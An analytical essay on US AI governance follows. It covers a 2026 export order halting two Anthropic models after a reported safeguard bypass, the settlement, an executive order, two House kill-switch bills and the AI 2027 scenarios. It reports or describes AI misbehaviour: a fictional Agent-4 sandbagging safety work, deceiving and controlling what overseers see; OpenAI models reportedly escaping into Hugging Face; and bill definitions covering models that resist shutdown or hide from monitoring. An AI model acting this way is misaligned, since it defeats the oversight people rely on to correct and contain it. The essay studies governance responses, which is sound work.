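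Anthropic's argument depends on its having set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin between what users could do and what would be dangerous. A minor bypass gets a user into that margin but no further. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

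The officials worried that if one bypass of the safeguards worked, a better one might release the rest of Mythos's abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can do the same small task. The worry is reasonable, but a single narrow bypass is weak evidence for it, and Anthropic had said at the release that it expected people to find some. Kingdon would have recognised this disagreement as ambiguity, because more facts about the flaw would not have settled it when the two sides were using the flaw to answer different questions.

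The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. Citing one unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, Amodei's rebuttal that afternoon addressed only one of the government's reasons.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

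The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once. The power to send one is a standing authority, like Kennedy's command of the Navy.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian customer in California as well as one in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. The only sure way to comply that evening was to switch both models off for everyone.

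On paper, the order was narrower than officials' 1 p.m. demand that Anthropic take the models down, but in practice it had the same effect. It is unclear whether Lutnick's department intended that effect or merely accepted it.

Lutnick cited two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that fit the case badly. One lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision is closer to the subject, but it still requires an export.

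It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

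The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign lab copy some of a model's abilities, it begins to resemble a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering a program. The rules on deemed exports exclude a program's machine-readable version, even though engineers can, with much labour, work back from it to the source code.

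Lawyers differed on how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

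None of this slowed the order. A company that faces criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards, so a standing authority can work within hours even if a court might later reject it. Lawyers had examined the objections to a blockade in 1961 and 1962, long before Kennedy needed one, but there is no public sign that anyone had done the same for an order against an AI model.

In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule with a closely related purpose. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Because the rule covered only weights, it would not have solved the problem of remote access, but it would at least have given officials a category written for AI models.

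### What else the officials could have done

Perhaps six to ten senior officials decided on the order, which Lutnick signed. Amodei was close to being a member of this group, because he could have made the order unnecessary by withdrawing the model himself. The group took about a day from Jassy's call to the letter. For the NSA and anyone else already worried about Mythos's foreign users, the decision period had begun weeks earlier.

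US officials had a policy window in Kingdon's sense, not just a deadline, because no law or physical fact forced them to act by Friday evening. They could have asked government testers to examine the bypass over the weekend, or confined the order to Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed. They could also have limited both models to approved organisations, as they did with Mythos 5 two weeks later. If they believed attackers could repeat Amazon's method, they might have thought delay too dangerous, but that was a judgement about risk.

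Officials had threatened export controls over the list of foreign users before Fable 5 became a product, and they then used the same controls in response to a flaw in its safeguards. Kingdon would expect the chosen measure to have such a history. Cohen, March and Olsen described solutions that arrive before their problems, and here officials moved an existing solution from one problem to another.

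Officials had a legal tool ready but apparently had not worked out its terms. They relied on a provision about particular countries to support a worldwide rule, and they did not identify the military-intelligence uses that concerned them. The first version of the order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model whose safeguards the government wanted the company to fix. Sources told Axios that the government had acted hastily and used a broad measure where it needed a precise one.

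### Whether anyone asked the technical testers

The government has its own testers for such questions at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the public evidence does not show that anybody asked them about Amazon's finding before the letter went out. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials asked the NSA about the finding and felt they had "proof". So they did consult technical experts, but if the earlier report is right, the NSA already wanted export controls.

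Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which such letters do not require (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments. He did not say whether or when CAISI had assessed this flaw. CAISI knew the models from earlier testing, so his answer could be accurate even if nobody contacted CAISI on 12 June.

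CAISI was certainly involved after the order. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was among those who led the first technical meetings on Monday 15 June. CAISI researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", although officials had found the original ones inadequate on 12 June. Anthropic has the most to gain from that verdict, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. Even so, a few days of testing before the order would have given officials test results to weigh against Amazon's report.

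### Why Amazon's call moved the matter

Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking the government for more control over companies like his. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He described the existing policy machinery as "slow and rickety". Anthropic also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, but nobody seems to have used any of these proposals on 12 June.

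The mandatory testing proposed in the essay needed a law, a tester and agreed standards. On the call, Jassy reported a fault in a product the public was already using, and an official who believed him could act on it that afternoon. He also reached the right person within hours, because White House staff sent him to Bessent.

Jassy was also unusually credible, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal, and because Amazon's own researchers had done the work. Amodei had given warnings too, but several officials distrusted him. The previous autumn, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

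The order had causes beyond one lucky appointment. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a government request for feedback, which suggests officials were already looking for faults. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He was defending the decision, so his statement isn't conclusive, but the NSA's earlier pressure supports it. My best guess is that the call determined the date, and that some restriction on Mythos was fairly likely that summer even without it.

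Jassy also doesn't fit the usual picture of a policy entrepreneur because, as far as anyone has reported, he raised a problem without proposing a remedy. He told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs, but the government acted against only one company. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. The case suggests that a trusted caller can open a policy window for a measure he didn't propose.

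### The 18 days that followed

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June, Logan Graham, who leads its testing of dangerous capabilities, went with the company's head of safeguards and a leading security researcher to explain how the safeguards worked. That day a senior official said a settlement would probably take more than a few days, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider impossible for any current model.

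The talks then shifted from whether Fable 5 was safe to how to judge future flaws, a question on which both sides could accept an answer. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for deciding when a bypass posed a serious danger.

During the same period, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for the legal and technical basis of the order, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. It is hard to tell how much these letters contributed to the order's reversal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets credit industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but treats this as analysis, not the official explanation.

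On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the problem was knowing who the users were, because Anthropic already had a list of vetted organisations from Project Glasswing but could not say who was using Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

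Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Johnson expects Fable 5 to become still harder to use for defensive security work.

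Nearly everything in the settlement existed before June in some form:

| Measure | Earlier form | What changed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Nearly two years of voluntary testing | Wider early access, covering the safeguards as well as the models |
| Vetted partners first | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | A formal exemption from the licence rule |
| A severity score for bypasses | The scoring system that engineers use for ordinary software flaws | A draft version for AI models |
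| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | Those already protecting Fable 5 | One more, aimed at the reported technique |

Prepared proposals had a better chance in this slower phase than on 12 June. The negotiators had two weeks instead of an afternoon, and they needed measures that would let both sides end the dispute. They chose measures that were already available and that Anthropic could promise without a new law. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect decisions made with little knowledge to be vulnerable to new findings. This case fits that fairly well, although the government changed its mind in return for commitments as well as in response to evidence.

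The severity score shows that Anthropic had the advantage in these talks. In Anthropic's draft, a bypass scores higher if it gives an attacker more than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a weapon, and is easy to obtain. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's tests. None of the four criteria measures whether a small bypass makes a larger one more likely, which was the officials' concern. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework, so the criteria may change, but whoever writes the first version of a standard has a good chance of deciding which arguments it takes into account.

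The settlement did not advance measures that needed Congress or an independent body, such as mandatory outside testing or a statutory process for blocking a release. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

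Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence rule back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. In July Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the President's June executive order. The next official who wants to stop a model within a day can copy the letter used in June, though its legal weaknesses are still largely unresolved.

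## What Washington took up after the June order

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, less time than Congress takes to handle almost anything. That fast decision did not replace the slow public agenda, and legislators still had work to do after the order ended. The White House privately settled its procedure for reviewing new models, while members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on who may stop a model, for how long and with what appeal.

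### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on the subject ten days before the Commerce Department acted. Under Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a review that developers could join if they wished. The steps are these:

1. Officials build a classified set of tests for models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting others, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
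2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days run before the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

Politico published a leaked draft of the order on 22 May, and Trump put off signing it. According to CBS News, he said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text Trump signed on 2 June nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The final order allows the government up to 30 days of access,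 down from 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult.

Trump's order gave nobody a new power to stop a release. It states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A routine clause later in the order preserves each department's existing legal authority. That authority included export control, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used on 12 June.

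Some commentators thought the voluntary review was in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argues that the order had set up involuntary preapproval from the start. It cites Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was then available only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Lee (2026) drew a similar conclusion three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress puts more weight on the export controls, which it says made the framework "voluntary" in name only.

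The second explanation seems more accurate. The order did not require OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier OpenAI had seen the government force a rival's models off the market. That may have been its reason, but this is a guess.

### A framework few people have read

The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August, and on the following Tuesday White House staff went through the finished framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they did not plan to publish it, and the executive order does not require them to. Industry had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. Attendees at the August meeting could read the final text but not scan or photograph it, so the companies that are supposed to follow it have to rely partly on memory.

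Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September, one source summed up the definition to Axios as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

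On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for its publication. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

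There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what the government worries about. The case for keeping the timetable or the rules for choosing partners secret is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody outside in a position to catch a mistake, and that there are no published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners.

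That proposal is specific and usable, but it arrived two months after the White House had finished the text. The softening up for this framework took place among the companies involved in the discussions, while outside specialists could only react to leaks. For the executive branch's own rules, then, fast decision-making did push the public agenda aside.

### Two bills on one day

On 23 July, almost six weeks after the June order, two bipartisan groups in the House introduced bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four colleagues.

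Most of the FRONTIER Act deals with routine oversight. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and tell the government about serious incidents. Larger developers would need yearly audits. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. Section 8 adds emergency orders, which overlap with the other bill.

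| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the order can reach | Running a model, and users' access to it | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part |
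| Duration | No expiry stated | Provisional order, up to 45 days; final order, 90 days and renewable |
| Appeal to the department | Petition within 48 hours; no answer in five days means refusal | Request for a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 more |
| Courts | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
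| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

Under the Lieu and Moran bill, a covered incident is one in which a model has interfered with an instruction to shut down, hidden its abilities or actions from monitoring, or gone out of control. The term also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The FRONTIER Act addresses future harm, defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

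Neither trigger fits the events of June well. As far as anyone has reported, no covered incident had taken place, so the Kill Switch Act would have given officials no power over Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to decide that a bypass Anthropic considered minor put dozens of lives or a billion dollars at risk. He could have decided that in an afternoon, because a provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination", not a technical assessment.

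The Secretary would still have had to explain his decision better than he did in the June letter. Every emergency order must describe in reasonable detail what creates the risk and state what would end the order. If the company could remove the danger with a repair, the order must describe that repair. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must also give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time.

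An order could also be much narrower than June's. The Secretary may restrict particular people, uses or means of access, or tie the restriction to missing safeguards. On 12 June he could have ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 offline until it blocked Amazon's technique, without reference to nationality.

The Kill Switch Act addresses whether a company is technically able to carry out an order. Developers would have to maintain the means to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The Homeland Security Secretary would also have to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down or moving essential services to an older version. These capabilities would give officials options between leaving a model running and shutting it down, but they would not have enabled Anthropic to identify which of its users were foreign.

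### Forty-five days without a judge

The FRONTIER Act's timetable favours the government at the start. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the company waits until day 10, the last day allowed, to ask for a hearing, the Secretary or an officer he picks has until day 40 to decide. The provisional order lapses on day 45, so the Secretary then has five days to replace it with a final one. A company that asks on day 1 gets its answer by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 at the latest. A company can go to court on ordinary legal grounds only against a final order, and filing a case does not suspend that order.

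A provisional order could last longer than the June order did without a judge ever considering whether the evidence justified it. A company could still argue that the Act itself was unconstitutional, but a customer's lawsuit apparently could not proceed if, like the one of 23 June, it was over whether the department had exceeded its powers. The Secretary must send both provisional and final orders to committees of Congress within three days, but he has to publish only the final ones.

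The drafters had some reason to keep judges out at first. If a court paused an order for a week to study the evidence, it might release what the order was meant to contain. Within the department, the Secretary at least bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, and he may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can go to court at once, but orders never expire on their own, so an official who loses interest could leave a model switched off indefinitely.

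The FRONTIER Act would also change who warns the government. In June, Amazon's chief executive did so on a call about something else. Under the bill, an outside body would have to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral, and a well-connected chief executive could still call first. But there would be an official route for warnings, from a body whose licence depends on its independence from the AI industry.

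### The only lawful route

One subsection of the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal officer, including the President, may limit a frontier developer's work on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to this section of the Act. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the company could sue.

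The clause shows how slow lawmaking shapes fast decisions. In June a few officials had no time to write a power that suited the case, so they used a 2018 export law. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the next group of officials would have a different power, and the old ones would no longer apply. The people debating whether a provisional order should last 30 or 45 days would have set the terms of a decision they might not hear about until it was over.

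The clause has a gap because whether it applies depends on the reason for an action. A later Secretary could copy Lutnick's June letter, treat the order as an export matter and avoid the word "catastrophic", much as Kennedy's officials called their blockade a quarantine. The drafters partly anticipated this by covering any action taken "in substantial part" on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but someone would still have to prove the real reason in court, probably weeks later.

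Informal pressure, such as the request from officials that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, would be harder to block. The clause covers "any action" that has the effect of restricting a model, which may include a request, but making a request unenforceable changes nothing because it has no legal force to begin with.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to the FRONTIER Act, so a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophe would be invalid. An order based on an incident that had already happened might still be valid. But an incident still under way is presumably also a "present" risk, which the FRONTIER Act counts as imminent.

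### What was old in the bills and what was new

The routine parts of the FRONTIER Act had a long enough history to fit Kingdon's account. California, New York and Illinois had already passed frontier safety laws, and Mintz (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits. OpenAI had proposed that Congress write those state laws into a federal law and then override them. The company called this "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The bill roughly follows that proposal. It sets federal duties on transparency, audits and incidents, and bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same areas.

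Obernolte and Trahan included most of this in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, stamped 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. The table of contents lists the audits, the outside verification bodies and the override of state laws, but no section on emergency orders. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By late July the sponsors had added cyber weapons to that definition and had added section 8 to the bill.

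In those seven weeks the government stopped two models over a cyber risk. The June order probably influenced the new section, particularly the clause that rules out other legal routes, but the only evidence is the timing. In his own explanation, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte refers to the speed of AI progress and "clear rules of the road" but names no event.

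In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to that admission. The bill text on Lieu's site is stamped 13 July, so the sponsors had a nearly finished bill ten days before they introduced it.

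The House bill may not have been written with the Hugging Face breach in mind. Its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the breach "an AI testing scare". The government could argue that a test stops being structured once a model breaks into another company's systems, but a drafter thinking of the breach would probably have settled that point. The bill looks more like a ready remedy attached to a new problem, which Kingdon calls coupling.

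The White House did less in response to the breach. It finished its framework within two weeks of the bills, after the breach became public, but included no procedure for companies to publicly report such incidents involving unreleased models. According to Axios, as of 9 September no federal law provided one either, and the state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting and defined government powers "in place before the next major incident".

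### Asking for more time

Other proposals that summer and autumn would have changed the pace of AI development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make it possible to slow down, but they could not be built in the week they were needed.

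On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, and called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's signature, which covered independent safety assessments, AI auditors, chatbots for children and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of these bills but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

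Lehane uses "window" to mean both a period when legislators are paying attention, as Kingdon does, and the time left to act, roughly as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. The first kind could close simply because the news moved on. Lehane's advice to accept bills that are "not exactly what we would have designed" makes sense for that kind, but it is riskier for the second if the rules turn out to be hard to revise.

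Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the most specific delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his September call for a slowdown.

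The executive order's 30 days concern the release of a model to partners, whereas Amodei's 60-day wait would apply inside the lab. An intelligence explosion would start there, and without the wait a lab could begin using the model before anyone outside had examined it. Sixty days is long enough to be useful, since Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in 15 days when the Treasury already had its options on paper. But it is far too short for a bill that nobody has drafted, so the wait would most help people who already had a text prepared.

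David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios report *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. The charge has some merit, because a compulsory wait for everyone tends to preserve the labs' current ranking, and Anthropic was near the top. Labs that help write the tests can also favour the risks they already handle well, as Anthropic's draft severity score did in June.

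The usual version of the capture complaint, that big companies use regulation to burden small rivals with paperwork, applies less well here, because Lehane wants the duties to fall on a handful of rich labs, and the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties do. The White House framework gives stronger grounds for concern about capture, since selected companies commented on a draft that their competitors and the public have never seen.

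### The bills and the new Congress

Neither bill had moved quickly. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In November, Amodei was still asking for a law. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before the 119th Congress ends at the start of January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

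Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in the November midterms and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas might finally reveal the framework, and perhaps the reasoning behind the June order. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well while the industry's did poorly, and it thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

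This election is a good policy window for the two bills because each has a Democratic sponsor and a finished text. But Trump would still have to sign either bill unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto, and signing the FRONTIER Act would mean giving up the kind of improvised order his administration used in June.

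## Scenarios and exercises in which a small group decides

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop an AI system that does most of a leading lab's research while a rival country is only months behind. The limited evidence about how a small group might choose comes from written scenarios and from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in a meeting room.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known scenario, follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, month by month through an intelligence explosion. The story has two endings, and a vote by ten people determines which one happens. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts. Their median dates were later, and in July 2025 they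 moved the median for the first key milestone another year and a half later.

### The vote on Agent-4

By September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, are doing nearly all of the company's research. OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress on AI algorithms every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It gets better at some safety research tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception even when its task gives it no reason to. Although none of this is proof, the researchers ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and have an older model, Agent-3, design a more transparent replacement. The executives hesitate, and in October somebody leaks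 the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*.

The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. This needs no new law because the White House can amend the government's existing contract with OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that Agent-4 might eventually take control. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

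The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Two members switching sides would reverse either result. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but they don't describe how any individual voted.

*AI 2027* gives no exact length for the deliberations, but the leak, the briefings and the vote all fall in October. If the committee took two weeks, OpenBrain would make about two years of ordinary progress on algorithms in that time. That is roughly five times the pace in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade, although it applies only to AI algorithms, not to technology as a whole.

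After the race vote, the company retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its model specification, which describes how it should behave. These changes remove the warning signs but not the problem. A later system controls what evidence the committee sees.

The slowdown committee also waits before switching Agent-4 off. It first cuts the shared memory through which the copies communicate, and the company brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, which contradict each other, giving the company enough evidence to shut the system down. Like Kennedy's quarantine, cutting the shared memory is reversible and gives the group time to learn more.

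### What the committee already had

Most of the options in the October debate had a history by then:

| Option | Earlier preparation | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Control through the government's contract | Contract from 2026, tightened in February 2027 | Used in October to create the committee |
| Nationalising OpenBrain | A staff memo to the President in February | The President declined, on advice from technology executives |
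| Giving OpenBrain its rivals' data centres | A White House contingency plan in August | Used in November, in the slowdown ending |
| Emergency shutdown of data centres | Agreed between officials and OpenBrain in August | No part in the October debate |
| Attacking Chinese data centres | The White House requested a Pentagon plan in August | Seemed too extreme in October |
| A treaty with China | Diplomats discussed possible terms in August | Seemed unlikely in October; talks in December led to nothing |
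| Shelving Agent-4 and returning to Agent-3 | The safety team proposed it in September | Adopted in stages, in the slowdown ending |

The measures that succeed are ones that somebody could carry out under an existing contract or law, or inside the company. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to bring more data centres under OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Although he already has this legal authority, he first bargains with the rival companies, whose leaders want a place in the merged project.

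The emergency shutdown is the most instructive failure. Officials had agreed on a system to shut down any data centre "where anything suspicious is detected", but when they had suspicious evidence two months later, they debated it. The story never identifies who was supposed to judge what counted as suspicious, and the trigger was useless without such a person.

This shows what some well-informed people find plausible, which is weaker evidence than a real case. The authors control both the preparation and the crisis, and a plan from August works in November because they decided it would. They wrote the race ending first, based on what they thought most likely, and added the other to depict a more hopeful outcome. They don't recommend either as a plan.

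The story also depends on OpenBrain's clear lead over other American companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each one month behind, which is closer to the industry of 2026. A committee attached to one company could then slow that company without slowing American AI development as a whole, so the deciding group would have to include people with power over all three companies.

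### Plan A and the agreement it needs

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. Under its proposal, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan depends on the two governments reaching an agreement by 2029. Alexander (2026), who wrote part of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A*.

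Some of what the regime needs would take years to prepare. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), inspectors would have to track 98.5 per cent of AI chips at audited sites. The technology for countries to check on each other without relying on trust would take one to two years to develop. For an agreement in 2029, that work would have to start in 2027 or 2028, before most of the politicians who would sign are likely to feel any urgency. The plan also assumes that it would take about ten years for anyone to build up a significant amount of untraceable computing power.

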